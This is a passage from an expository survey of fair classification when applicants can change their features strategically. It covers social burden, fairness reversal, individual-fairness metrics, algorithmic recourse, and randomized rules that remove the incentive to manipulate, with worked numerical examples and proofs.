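All four would get in without the subsidy. Members of A are also worse off, since they face the higher cut-off without any help. In another of the paper's examples, with linear costs, both groups and the institution would be better off if nobody could change their features.

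The theorem shows only that such cases exist. Hu and colleagues point out that subsidies do not always have this effect, and that an institution can prevent it by accepting the same people after introducing the subsidy as it did before. The harm occurs because the institution is free to raise the cut-off in response to the subsidy.

### Equal acceptance rates with unequal costs

*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) shows that group fairness requirements, such as equal acceptance rates, do not necessarily limit the gap in social burden between groups. A group's social burden depends on how many of its qualified members fall below the cut-off and on how far below it they are. Constraints on acceptance rates control the number of people below the cut-off but not their distance from it.

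Suppose two groups each have ten qualified people, the cut-off is 0.6, and raising a score costs everyone 10 per unit. Eight people in each group are above the cut-off. The other two score 0.58 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. On the original scores, both groups have an acceptance rate of 80%, but reaching the cut-off would cost the remaining two people 0.2 each in the first group and 2 each in the second. Averaged over all ten people, the burden is 0.04 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. After people respond, the acceptance rates also differ, because the two at 0.58 raise their scores and the two at 0.4 give up.

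Keswani and Celis therefore train the rule under a constraint that keeps the difference between the groups' social burdens below a chosen limit. Equal burdens do not guarantee equal acceptance rates either. In a third group of ten, with nine people above the cut-off and one at 0.56, the average burden would be 0.04, the same as in the first group, but the acceptance rate on the original scores would be 90% instead of 80%. An institution that wants equal burdens and equal rates therefore has to require both.

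### Fairness reversal

People's responses can also undo the equal acceptance rates that a fair rule was designed to achieve. A rule trained for group fairness can have a smaller gap between groups than an ordinary rule when both are applied to people's original features, but a gap at least as large as the ordinary rule's once people respond. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023) call this fairness reversal in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*.

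Suppose a bank raises its ordinary cut-off of 0.6 to 0.7 because this narrows the gap in acceptance rates between two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 10 people score from 0.5 up to 0.6, 30 score from 0.6 up to 0.7, and 30 score 0.7 or more. In group B, the corresponding numbers are 30, 10 and 20. Everyone has a manipulation range of 0.1.

| Cut-off | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap |
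|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, nobody responds | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.7, nobody responds | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.6, people respond | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.7, people respond | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The higher cut-off excludes 30 members of A and only 10 members of B, which narrows the gap before anyone responds. But everyone it excludes is within 0.1 of it and can get back in by responding. Under the ordinary cut-off, only people just below 0.6 gain from responding, and most of them belong to B.

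In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, an earlier version of the study, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) prove a general result for rules based on a single score. They assume that the gap between the groups rises and then falls as the cut-off increases. This follows from a condition on the data that they found almost always held in practice. People's responses lower the effective cut-offs of both the fair rule and the ordinary one. If the fair rule has the higher cut-off, it ends up less fair than the ordinary rule for some range of manipulation budgets, meaning the most that people will spend. If it has the lower cut-off, no budget has this effect.

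The 2023 paper tests more complex rules on five standard datasets, covering income, crime, law school results, school maths grades and credit. Reversals were common but not universal, and tended to occur when the fair rule had become more selective, mainly by rejecting members of the advantaged group. In a law school example where the fair rule instead accepted more people from both groups, it remained fairer than the ordinary rule over a broad range of budgets. With very large budgets, the gap disappeared under every rule because everyone could get in. This suggests that an institution that expects people to respond should try to achieve fairness by accepting more members of the disadvantaged group before it considers rejecting more members of the advantaged group.

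### Hiding the fairness constraint

As another precaution, the institution could hide which fairness constraint it uses. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that full secrecy has its own drawbacks. In their model, people who do not know the constraint cannot accurately target the features that would get them accepted. The paper proves that fewer qualified people then get in, and that both groups put more resources into manipulation.

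As a compromise between a public constraint and a hidden one, Lv, Zheng and colleagues propose publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies. The list might contain equal acceptance rates, two other group requirements and no constraint at all. A person starts by considering all four equally likely, changes their features in the way that has the best expected payoff, and revises these beliefs after seeing the decision. This can continue for up to 40 rounds. Lv, Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap between groups is smaller than with a public constraint and that welfare is higher than with a hidden one. Welfare in this theorem means the number of qualified people accepted minus manipulation costs. In tests on three real datasets and one synthetic one, their method produced a smaller gap in acceptance rates than a public constraint did.

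But the paper also proves that people's beliefs converge on the true constraint. Once people know it, they are in the same position as if the institution had published it, so any protection against reversal should come mainly while they are still learning it. The paper's results are consistent with this. At one learning speed, the gap in acceptance rates grew from 0.173 after 5 rounds to 0.192 after 40, while the measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.550 to 0.581. Few borrowers or students apply to the same institution 40 times, and those who apply only once would face something close to full secrecy. Applicants can also share what they learn, which would shorten the period of protection.

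### Averages and individuals

All these measures are averages over groups, and an average can hide large differences between individuals. A group has a social burden of 0.4 if reaching the cut-off costs every qualified member 0.4, but also if it costs half of them nothing and the other half 0.8. A constraint on the gap between groups does not distinguish these two cases, so it permits a rule under which two people with almost the same features face very different costs.

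Individual burdens alone can miss a jump in the costs people incur. In the worked example, the applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 have nearly equal burdens, 1.01 and 0.99, but only the second incurs the cost. To detect this jump, a standard has to compare the costs incurred by each pair of people, as Zuo and Khalili do with a Lipschitz condition on expected costs.

Differences in costs between groups also complicate such comparisons. Suppose two applicants both start at 0.52 and face a cut-off of 0.6, but raising the score costs one of them 10 per unit and the other 20. The first reaches the cut-off at a cost of 0.80 and gets in, while the second would face a cost of 1.60 and stays out. A similarity metric based only on original scores puts the two at distance zero and so requires the same treatment for both, but a metric that included costs could place them far apart.

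## What counts as similar when features can change

Dwork and colleagues leave the choice of a similarity metric to regulators and public debate, so they do not settle whether the metric should account for differences in manipulation cost. Critics see problems with relying on a metric even when features are fixed, and some of these problems become harder to solve when people can change their features.

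### Objections to relying on a metric

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness is a useful tool but cannot be the definition of fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, yet applicants who would have done well there can complain that they were treated unfairly. Fleisher does not accept that this is only a case of injustice and that fairness is narrower, since the complaint still seems apt and a notion of fairness that permits such a rule would do little to make algorithms more ethical. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, points out that rejecting everyone need not be discrimination, because it singles out no group, and that it would badly hurt an institution that has to accept somebody.

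Choosing the metric also requires prior moral judgements. Fleisher compares two admissions systems that both use race. One has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and its predictions are accurate partly because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a white applicant with 1400 points and a black applicant with 1250 may count as similar. Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric, so the condition cannot be used to determine which system is fair. Dwork and colleagues could accept this, since they leave that judgement to society, but then the condition only applies a view of fairness that people reached by other means.

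Asking human judges which people are similar does not avoid the difficulty. Averaging many judgements reduces random errors but not biases that the judges share, so Fleisher recommends checking group statistics as well. It may also be impossible to measure some values on a single scale. An admissions officer may be unable to rank a gifted musician against a gifted chemist, and still be unable to do so after one of them gets a slightly better grade. If the two had been equal, the better grade would have put that applicant ahead. Räz suggests that a weaker condition than a numerical distance may suit such cases.

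Fleisher also cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a distance-based rule of treating like cases alike forbids sharp limits such as a minimum driving age. Every fixed cut-off has this problem, so anyone who defends one has to claim either that the sharp line is fair or that its convenience outweighs the unfairness.

### How a fair score can still single out a group

Dwork and colleagues introduced individual fairness partly because an institution can satisfy statistical parity and still mistreat individuals. Räz proves that, conversely, an institution that predicts scores can alter a score that satisfies individual fairness so that it harms one group more than another but still satisfies individual fairness.

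One method is a local contraction, in which the institution lowers scores between 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.5, lowers all higher scores by 0.1 and leaves lower scores unchanged. No two people's scores end up further apart than before, so the Lipschitz condition still holds. Suppose half of one group scores 0.6 and half 0.8, while half of a second group scores 0.4 and half 1.0. Both groups average 0.7. After the contraction, the first group averages 0.60 and the second 0.65, because everyone in the first group loses 0.1 but only half of the second group does.

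A folding map does twice as much damage. It reverses the order of scores between 0.5 and 0.6, so that 0.52 becomes 0.48 and 0.58 becomes 0.42, and lowers all higher scores by 0.2. The groups' averages fall to 0.5 and 0.6. Again, the map never increases the distance between two scores, but it ranks some stronger candidates below weaker ones, which makes possible the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent.

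These methods need groups with different score distributions, because if the distributions are very similar, the institution cannot hurt one group without hurting the other about as much. Requiring the institution to preserve the order of scores would rule out folding but not contraction, which Räz thinks could also arise innocently when an institution normalises its scores. A parity requirement would catch both changes in the example. Individual and group fairness therefore protect against different abuses, and Räz recommends combining them.

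Räz also shows that the choice of features can make the condition trivial. If the data include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint, and the metric puts any two distinguishable people at distance 1, then every rule satisfies the condition, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The strength of the condition depends on how much weight the metric gives to features that set individuals apart. Manipulation cost could be such a feature. An institution that gives it enough weight in the metric can justify almost any difference in treatment between people with different costs.

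### Learning from a few comparisons

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, do not try to reconstruct an unknown metric from expert judgements, as Dwork and colleagues suggested. In their model, the institution sees a small random sample of pairs, with a noisy estimate of each distance, and the metric may be too irregular for anyone to learn. Someone specifies a large collection of sets of pairs, for example all pairs of a salaried and a self-employed applicant. For each set S, the rule f must satisfy

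average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. The sample needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so squaring that number roughly doubles the sample. It also grows as the tolerance shrinks and as the smallest set becomes rarer.

This approach gives up the guarantee for each pair. If the pairs in a set are 0.01 apart on average and τ is 0.01, then in at least 90% of them the difference in treatment exceeds the distance by no more than 0.2. In the remaining pairs, it may exceed the distance by more. Very small sets get no protection of their own. In the worked example with evenly spread scores, only about one pair in 5,000 has one person between 0.49 and 0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 0.51. If every set must contain at least 1% of all pairs, the institution cannot check these pairs separately, even though the step at 0.5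 divides them.

The collection must therefore be rich. Kim and colleagues warn that if it only compares broad groups, a lender could treat unqualified members of one group better than qualified members of another. But a richer collection requires more data and computation. They prove that unless a method's predictions are nearly useless, the sample it needs grows at least with the logarithm of the number of sets. They also prove that no efficient algorithm finds accurate fair predictions for every possible collection if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

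### Same features, different costs

Even a fully known metric does not settle whether to compare people's original features or their changed ones. Suppose applicants A and B both have a score of 0.55, the cut-off is 0.6, and acceptance is worth 1 to each. Raising a score costs A 10 per unit and B 25 per unit. Reaching the cut-off would therefore cost A 0.50 and B 1.25, so A raises the score to 0.6 and is accepted, while B stays at 0.55 and is rejected.

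If the metric compares original features, A and B are at distance zero, so the Lipschitz condition allows no difference between them, whatever the constant K. Yet A gets decision 1 at a cost of 0.50, for a net payoff of 0.50, while B gets decision 0 at no cost, for a net payoff of 0. This leaves B substantially worse off than A. The applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 in the worked example also got opposite decisions, but their net payoffs were almost equal.

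Randomising the cut-off doesn't solve this. A gets in at any cut-off up to 0.65, but B gets in only at cut-offs up to 0.59. If the cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, A's chance of acceptance is 75% and B's is 45%. Zuo and Khalili, who measure Euclidean distance between original features, avoid the problem in their main analysis by giving everyone the same cost function. They let costs differ only in an extension, where each group has its own random cut-off.

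Separate cut-offs can equalise decisions without equalising costs. With a fixed cut-off of 0.6 for people with A's costs and 0.54 for people with B's, everyone who starts at 0.5 or above gets in. But A still incurs a cost of 0.50, while B now incurs none. A rule under which neither A nor B gains by moving would avoid both problems.

If people are compared by their original features, they cannot alter the comparison by responding to the rule. When people game the rule, their original features are also a better guide to who is qualified. The main drawback is practical, because the institution sees only the changed features and has to infer the original ones from what it knows about people's costs of changing them.

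### Distance in changed features

The institution can check a condition on changed features directly. Lv and colleagues require equal decisions for any two people whose features are within a fixed distance δ of each other after manipulation. The Lipschitz version limits the difference in decisions to K times the distance between the two people's changed features. A has moved to 0.6 and B is still at 0.55, a distance of 0.05, so the Lipschitz version permits opposite decisions if K is at least 20.

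If costs per unit have an upper limit, a fixed cut-off always satisfies this version for a large enough K. Someone whose cost is k per unit and who is less than 1/k below the cut-off will move up to it, so anyone who remains rejected is at least 1/k below. If nobody's cost exceeds 25 per unit, accepted and rejected people end up at least 0.04 apart, and K = 25 is enough. The step at the effective cut-off breaks every Lipschitz condition on original features, but it causes no violation here because everyone just below the published cut-off has moved up to it.

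But this makes the condition a poor test of whether the rule treated people fairly. A and B started out equal, and B counts as different only because A changed their features and B could not do the same. The version with a fixed δ can be much stricter. If δ is 0.05, an institution that accepts A must also accept B because B is within 0.05 of A, then everyone within 0.05 of B, and so on down the scale until it reaches a gap wider than 0.05. Lv and colleagues also argue that such a requirement encourages people to copy applicants who were accepted.

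### The cost of turning into the other person

Another possible distance is what one person would have to pay to acquire the other's features. It is in the same units as the value of acceptance, and it reflects what people can actually do. If everyone has the same cost function c, and a direct move never costs more than a detour, then every rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition for net payoffs with K = 1. A person at x can take on the features y and then do whatever a person at y would do, so

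net payoff at x ≥ net payoff at y − c(x, y).

Under every rule, nobody is worse off than another person by more than it would cost to change their own features to match that person's. This property is appealing, but it cannot distinguish fair rules from unfair ones.

When costs differ, the condition can be violated. A and B have the same original features, so each could adopt the other's at no cost, yet their net payoffs differ by 0.50. The argument above fails because B would need A's lower costs as well as A's features to match A's net payoff.

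The result changes if one measures the distance after A has moved. B's cost of reaching A would then be 1.25, so the condition permits opposite decisions even with K = 1. The same is true of every rejected person, since anyone who could reach an accepted score at a cost below 1 would have done so. The condition therefore allows worse treatment of B as B's costs rise. The measure also depends on direction, because A might be able to lower a score to B's level without effort. A similarity metric has to give the same distance in both directions, so one would have to use the larger of the two costs or combine them.

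### Comparing a person with a counterfactual twin

Work on *algorithmic recourse*, the changes that would get a rejected person accepted, compares the effort required of different people more directly. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) distinguishes two standards. Recourse is fair between groups if acceptance takes the same effort on average in each group. It is fair to an individual if acceptance would have taken that person the same effort had their sex, ethnicity or other protected attribute been different.

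von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, formalise the individual standard with a causal model. They infer the unobserved factors behind a person's features, switch the protected attribute while keeping those factors fixed, and calculate what the features would then have been. The result is the person's counterfactual twin. The unfairness of a rule is the largest difference in recourse cost between any person and a twin.

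Their main example has two groups with the same average income, but incomes in one group are twice as spread out. A bank issues credit cards to everyone with above-average income, and in the example these are exactly the people who should get one. The rule accepts half of each group. Switching group would change nobody's decision, so the rule meets a standard called counterfactual fairness. Yet a rejected person in the more spread-out group needs twice the rise in income that they would need in the other group. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also concludes that equal predictions do not guarantee equal recourse costs. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) finds that the two standards also identify different people. In synthetic data and German credit data, people whose decision would have changed with their group had lower recourse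 costs, because they tended to be closer to the decision boundary.

von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested recourse on the Adult dataset, which holds more than 45,000 records about people's work and personal circumstances. For 80 people whom the classifier rejected, recourse costs differed from those of their twins by 24.32 on average. In the most extreme case, an older woman from outside the United States had a recourse cost of 67.0, while the twin who was an older American man had a cost of 5.5. Her cheapest route to acceptance was to work 92 hours a week instead of 25, and his was to get a professional degree. The 67.0 is simply the number of additional hours, so the comparison treats an hour of work a week as equivalent to a step in education. The routes clearly differ, but the size of the gap depends on this arbitrary scale.

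A classifier achieves individually fair recourse if it uses only features that the protected attribute does not influence, provided the twins have the same possible actions at the same costs. In one simulation, restricting the features this way reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 65.5%. Adding the unobserved background factors brought accuracy back to 86.5%, but the simulation used their true values, which a real institution would have to estimate. Evidence is mixed on how much accuracy is lost by equalising average costs between groups. The 2026 survey reports small losses, but when von Kügelgen and colleagues tested a 2019 method, accuracy fell to 68.1% on one synthetic dataset and hardly fell on others.

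Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider subsidies as an alternative to changing the classifier. In the credit card example, a subsidy for the poorest members of the more spread-out group moves them closer to the boundary without changing anyone's decision, which narrows the gap in costs. The rule stays fixed here, whereas the subsidies that Hu and colleagues studied could do harm because the institution raised its cut-off in response.

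Whether the twin standard protects B depends on why B's costs are high. If they are high because of B's group, B's twin has A's costs and would have a recourse cost of 0.50 instead of 1.25, so B's recourse is unfair. If they are high because B lives far from a test centre, and B would live there whatever their group, the twin's recourse cost is also 1.25, and B's recourse is not unfair by this standard. A and B could still count as alike under a similarity metric in that case.

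### Closeness in true qualification

The institution ultimately cares whether a person is qualified, so the metric could compare people's chances of being qualified. Räz defines a version of this called absolute individual fairness, which requires that any two people whose features imply the same probabilities for the true outcome get the same probabilities for each prediction. If the score is the chance of being qualified and A's move is gaming, A still has a 55% chance after moving, the same as B. The institution must then treat them alike, but a cut-off of 0.6 treats them differently.

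This standard ignores differences in features that are irrelevant to the task, and people can't change the comparison by gaming their features. But an institution can only estimate a person's chances, and the estimate depends on which features it uses. With very detailed features, hardly any two people have exactly the same chance, so Räz's version constrains almost no decisions. It would allow opposite decisions for chances of 55% and 55.01%. A Lipschitz condition on the difference in chances would prevent this.

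Fleisher raises a deeper objection to a related approach, which requires that people with greater merit always do better. Oppression affects who acquires merit, so a rule that follows merit closely is likely to reproduce oppression's effects. Comparing people by true qualification has the same weakness. Even if B would have had a 70% chance with A's opportunities, this standard compares A and B by the chances they actually have.

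### Correcting for unequal access

A similarity metric may fail to reflect potential that people could not develop because they had unequal access to resources. Dwork and colleagues mention this as a justification for affirmative action. One of the strongest members of a disadvantaged group may be more similar to one of the strongest people outside it than to someone outside it with the same score. To address this, they suggest adjusting the distances between groups while leaving those within each group largely unchanged. The new metric should stay as close as possible to the old one while making the Earthmover distance between the groups small.

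One way to apply the idea to A and B is to compare the effort behind their scores. Suppose both once scored 0.51 and then raised their scores to 0.55, which took A 0.40 units of effort and B 1.00. With B's effort, A would have reached 0.61, so B resembles a third applicant, C, who scores 0.61 and needs as much effort as A to raise a score by the same amount. The institution accepts C and rejects B, although the corrected distance between them is zero, so the rule violates the condition for every K.

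The correction increases the distance between A and B from zero to 0.06, so the Lipschitz condition now allows them to be treated more differently than before. Because a distance has no direction, the condition allows that difference to favor A, even though B deserves better treatment. The condition protects B only through the comparison with C.

The correction also requires judging which costs reflect unequal access and which reflect choices. And a lender may lose money if it treats potential as present ability to repay. As a compromise, Kim and colleagues propose a metric that combines credit scores with a measure that treats the top percentiles of each group alike. The weights on the two parts would determine how far the correction goes.

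### If the change is real improvement

If A's move from 0.55 to 0.6 is real improvement, A and B end up 0.05 apart in true qualification, so the institution has a reason to prefer A. For each measure, the table gives the smallest K that allows the institution to accept A and reject B.

| Measure of distance | Distance between A and B | Smallest K |
|---|---|---|
| original features | 0 | none is enough |
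| changed features | 0.05 | 20 |
| cost of taking on the other's features, before A moves | 0 | none is enough |
| cost of taking on the other's features, after A moves | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| true qualification, if A is gaming | 0 | none is enough |
| true qualification, if A improves | 0.05 | 20 |
| corrected for effort, as above | 0.06 | about 17 |

When people really improve, the case for comparing changed features is stronger, because those features now describe what people can do. B still has a complaint, because A improved at a cost of 0.50 and the same improvement would have cost B 1.25. But the complaint is now about the unequal opportunity to improve rather than the decision. Lowering B's costs would address this more directly than accepting B at 0.55, and it would also benefit the institution, since B would become more qualified.

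The distinction between gaming and improvement also matters when estimating how much a person has to do to be accepted. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that a real change to one feature affects others. A higher income, for example, usually leads to higher savings. A method that treats each feature as separate may therefore overstate the effort required.

### Measuring unfairness person by person

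Researchers have not agreed on how to measure violations of individual fairness. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) finds that studies apply such measures inconsistently and that none stands out. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good notion should rest on comparisons, leave finite evidence of any failure, and give unfairness a direction, for example by ordering the possible decisions. Comparing A and B on their original features meets all three criteria, because the pair alone proves a violation for every K and B is clearly the one harmed. When no two people are at distance zero, a finite list of pairs can show a violation for a given K, but not for every K at once.

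A common measure, called consistency, compares each person's prediction with the average for their k nearest neighbours. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses it in the form

average over all people of |f(x) − average of f over the k nearest neighbours of x|,

where a lower value means a fairer rule. The paper reports a concern raised by Waller and colleagues in 2025 that the averaging may hide unfairness to individuals and that the result is sensitive to the metric.

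In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) give each person a separate score, where zero is best, and weight closer neighbours more heavily. If every pair within distance τ satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant K, nobody's score exceeds K times τ. But low scores don't guarantee that the condition holds. Someone with a 0.5 chance of acceptance and two equally close neighbours with chances of 0 and 1 scores zero, even though their chance differs from each neighbour's by 0.5. Someone with no neighbours within τ also scores zero, so Zhao and Ng separately report how many people have neighbours within that distance.

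They also note that a person's number can change when the people around them change, even if the person's own prediction stays the same. Responses to a decision rule can cause this. Take ten people with a score of 0.55, five with A's costs and five with B's, and a cut-off of 0.6. On original features, with each person included in their own average as in Zhao and Ng's method, everyone's prediction is 0.5 away from the average. On changed features with τ = 0.04, the five who moved are surrounded only by accepted people and the five who stayed only by rejected ones, so everyone's number is zero.

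## Rules that leave no reason to manipulate

Applicants A and B both began at 0.55 but fared differently because only A had the means to change their features. If a rule gave neither of them a reason to do so, their final features would be the same as their original ones. It would then not matter which set of features the metric compares, and neither applicant would spend resources on changing them. Braverman and Garg build such rules by letting the chance of acceptance rise gradually, and they prove that under certain assumptions an institution can do no better.

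### The cost of moving as a distance

Someone who moves from x to x' raises their chance of acceptance by f(x') − f(x) and pays c(x, x'). If acceptance is worth 1, the move leaves them no better off whenever

f(x') − f(x) ≤ c(x, x').

A rule that satisfies this inequality for every x and x' gives nobody a reason to change their features. In the worked example, where raising a score costs 10 per unit, the chance of acceptance may rise by at most 0.1 for each 0.01 of score. One such rule rejects everyone below 0.45, accepts everyone from 0.55 upward, and accepts anyone with a score s between the two with probability 10(s − 0.45). The institution can apply it by drawing a cut-off uniformly at random between 0.45 and 0.55.

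An applicant at 0.50 could move to 0.55 and be certain of acceptance, but the move would cost 0.50 and raise their chance by the same amount, from 0.50 to 1. Braverman and Garg assume that people stay put when the gain only equals the cost. An institution that doubts this assumption can make the slope slightly gentler. The applicants at 0.499 and 0.501, who got opposite decisions under the fixed cut-off, now have chances of 0.49 and 0.51, and neither incurs a cost.

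The inequality is a Lipschitz condition with K = 1 and manipulation cost as the distance. It differs from the 2011 condition of Dwork and colleagues only in that moving up and moving down can have different costs, whereas their distance is the same in both directions. Braverman and Garg let people lower their scores without effort. If a lower score carried a better chance of acceptance, people with higher scores would have a reason to lower theirs, so the condition also requires that the chance of acceptance never falls as the score rises. The 2011 condition does not require this. The requirement disappears if people cannot lower their scores at all, as Zuo and Khalili assume.

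### Where randomness improves accuracy

Braverman and Garg give an example in which a random rule is more accurate than any fixed rule. Half of all applicants have feature 1 and are unqualified, the other half have feature 2 and are qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. A fixed rule can accept everyone, accept nobody, or accept only feature 2, in which case everyone with feature 1 moves and gets in too. Each gets half the decisions right. If the institution instead always accepts feature 2 and accepts feature 1 with probability 0.5, moving would raise a person's chance of acceptance by 0.5 at a cost of 0.5, so nobody moves. The institution then decides correctly about all the qualified people and half of the unqualified ones, for an accuracy of 0.75.

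The fixed rules fail because there is no feature 3 that only qualified people would find worthwhile to reach. In the worked example, the cut-off can be raised to 0.6. But if raising a score cost only 1 per unit, it would be worthwhile for everyone to reach even the top score of 1, so every fixed cut-off would let everyone in. If scores are evenly spread and equal to the chance of being qualified, letting everyone in would be right half the time. A rule that accepted each person with a probability equal to their score would give no one a reason to change their score and would be right two thirds of the time.

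*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the comparison to any number of features. The best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is a random rule that puts all its probability on one option. Geary and Gouk argue that the random rule is strictly more accurate if the best fixed rule makes errors, another fixed rule is equally accurate, and no single response is best against both. This could happen when two features carry similar information, since faking one helps against only one of the rules and faking both is harder. But the proof assumes that a response aimed at one rule reduces errors under the other. That is plausible when the people who change their features are unqualified, but qualified people who must change theirs to be accepted may prepare for the wrong rule and be wrongly rejected.

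### The most efficient rule

Accuracy alone ignores what people spend. Braverman and Garg define the efficiency of a rule as its accuracy minus the average cost that qualified people incur. Unlike social burden, this counts only costs that people actually pay. Take a person who is qualified with probability h, and who after responding has an acceptance probability p and has paid c. This person contributes

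p·h + (1 − p)(1 − h) − h·c

to efficiency, which is the average over everyone.

Theorem 1 assumes that the costs of changing features are the same for everyone and never negative, that moving to less qualified features is free, and that a direct move never costs more than a detour (the costs are subadditive). Under these assumptions, some rule that gives no one a reason to change their features is at least as efficient as any other rule, including rules that people manipulate.

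The proof starts from a rule f with the highest possible efficiency, whatever it looks like, and turns it into a rule g that leaves everyone in place. For each x, let

g(x) = max over y of f(y) − c(x, y).

This is the best net payoff that a person at x can get under f. The new rule uses that payoff as the person's acceptance probability. It is at most 1 because f is at most 1 and costs are never negative. It is at least 0 because staying at x costs nothing.

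The central step is to show that g obeys the cost limit. Let y' be the best target for a person at x'. Someone at x could go to y' as well, and a direct move costs at most as much as going through x'. Therefore

g(x) ≥ f(y') − c(x, y') ≥ f(y') − c(x', y') − c(x, x') = g(x') − c(x, x').

Rearranging gives g(x') − g(x) ≤ c(x, x'), so nobody gains by moving under g. As before, this limit on differences in net payoff holds for any rule f, efficient or not, so the construction turns any rule into one that people have no reason to manipulate.

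It remains to check that g is as efficient as f. Suppose that under f a person at x pays c to move, and let δ be the amount by which their chance of acceptance is lower under g. If people choose the highest net payoff, δ equals c. Braverman and Garg instead let people go for the highest acceptance probability that is worth its cost, and then δ lies somewhere between 0 and c. Either way, the person's contribution to efficiency changes by

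(1 − h)·δ + h·(c − δ),

which is never negative. An unqualified person is less likely to get in by mistake, which is a gain of δ. A qualified person is also less likely to get in, but saves a cost at least as large. So g is no less efficient than f, and since f was the best possible, g is too.

Applying this construction to the worked example's fixed cut-off of 0.6 gives a rule whose acceptance probability rises from 0 at a score of 0.5 to 1 at 0.6. The applicant at 0.55, who used to incur a manipulation cost of 0.50 to be certain of acceptance, now has an even chance at no cost. Nobody's net payoff changes, but efficiency rises from 0.723 to 0.747. Shifting the sloped section to scores between 0.45 and 0.55 raises efficiency to 0.749, the highest possible value.

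The table repeats the comparison for lower costs. Scores are again evenly spread, and each equals the chance of being qualified. Accuracy and efficiency are the same for the rules in the last column because nobody incurs any cost.

| Cost per unit of score | Best accuracy, fixed cut-off | Best efficiency, fixed cut-off | Best rule that leaves everyone in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.724 | 0.749 |
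| 5 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 0.747 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

In the first three rows, the fixed cut-off is slightly more accurate than the random rule, which does better only when costs are included. The values in the last column fall as the cost of moving falls, and Braverman and Garg prove that this holds in general. A rule that leaves everyone in place at a low cost also does so at a higher one, so when the cost is higher the institution has at least as many rules to choose from.

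### Rules that come close to the limit

A rule that slightly exceeds the cost limit leaves only a slight reason to manipulate. Wu and colleagues make this precise with an approximate version of individual fairness, in which

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ α·c(x, x') + β

for every pair, where α is at least 1 and β is at least 0. A person who moves from x to x' gains the rise in their chance minus the cost, and therefore at most

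α·c(x, x') + β − c(x, x') = (α − 1)·c(x, x') + β.

In Braverman and Garg's case, α = 1 and β = 0, so the gain is zero. The derivation uses only the limit on upward jumps, so it also holds for one-sided costs.

In the worked example, a rule whose acceptance probability rises by 12 per unit of score instead of 10 has α = 1.2. The probability goes from 0 to 1 over a score range of about 0.083, so climbing the whole range costs 0.83 and yields a net gain of 0.17, the most the bound allows. The term β covers sudden jumps in the probability. If the institution draws its cut-off at random from N evenly spaced values between 0.45 and 0.55, the probability rises in steps of 1/N, and someone just below a step can gain almost 1/N at almost no cost. The gain is at most 0.1 with ten possible cut-offs but can be almost 1 with a single fixed cut-off.

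By the same reasoning, the original 2011 condition prevents manipulation whenever the similarity metric d never exceeds the cost c, although it wasn't designed to. Under a rule that satisfies the condition, a move from x to x' gains at most d(x, x') − c(x, x'), so nobody moves. The best fair rule for the three applicants with scores of 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8 gave them chances of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Going from 0.3 to 0.8 would cost 5 and add 0.5, so that rule would have worked just as well if the applicants had been able to change their scores.

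### The cheapest mover sets the limit

Theorem 1 assumes that everyone has the same costs. If costs differ and the institution cannot see them, a rule leaves everyone in place only if it meets the limit for the person with the lowest cost of moving. Economists call the same inequality falsification-proofness and have studied it mainly for goods such as school places and public housing. *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) is one example. Its *Online Appendix* shows that the relevant cost for each pair of scores is the lowest cost of the move divided by the value of the prize, so people who want the prize more count as having lower costs.

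If a rule gives even the person with the lowest cost of changing their score no reason to do so, it treats people with the same score alike, whatever their costs. Suppose A and B have the same score, and each additional unit raises the probability of acceptance by 10 percentage points. If a one-unit change has a cost equivalent to 10 points for A and 25 for B, neither has a reason to change their score. They therefore have the same chance of acceptance, and neither incurs a cost.

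However, removing every reason to manipulate can greatly reduce efficiency. Suppose 99% of people have a cost of 10 per unit and 1% have a cost of 1. To leave everyone in place, the rule can rise by at most 1 per unit, and efficiency falls from 0.749 to 0.667, the same as if everyone had a cost of 1. If the institution keeps the steeper rule instead, everyone in the 1% who starts below 0.55 moves up to 0.55 and is accepted. The other 99% stay where they are, and efficiency is 0.746. So when differences in cost are hidden, the most efficient rule may be one that some people manipulate. The proof of Theorem 1 fails here because two people with the same features but different costs have different net payoffs, and the institution cannot turn these into different acceptance probabilities without knowing which person has which cost.

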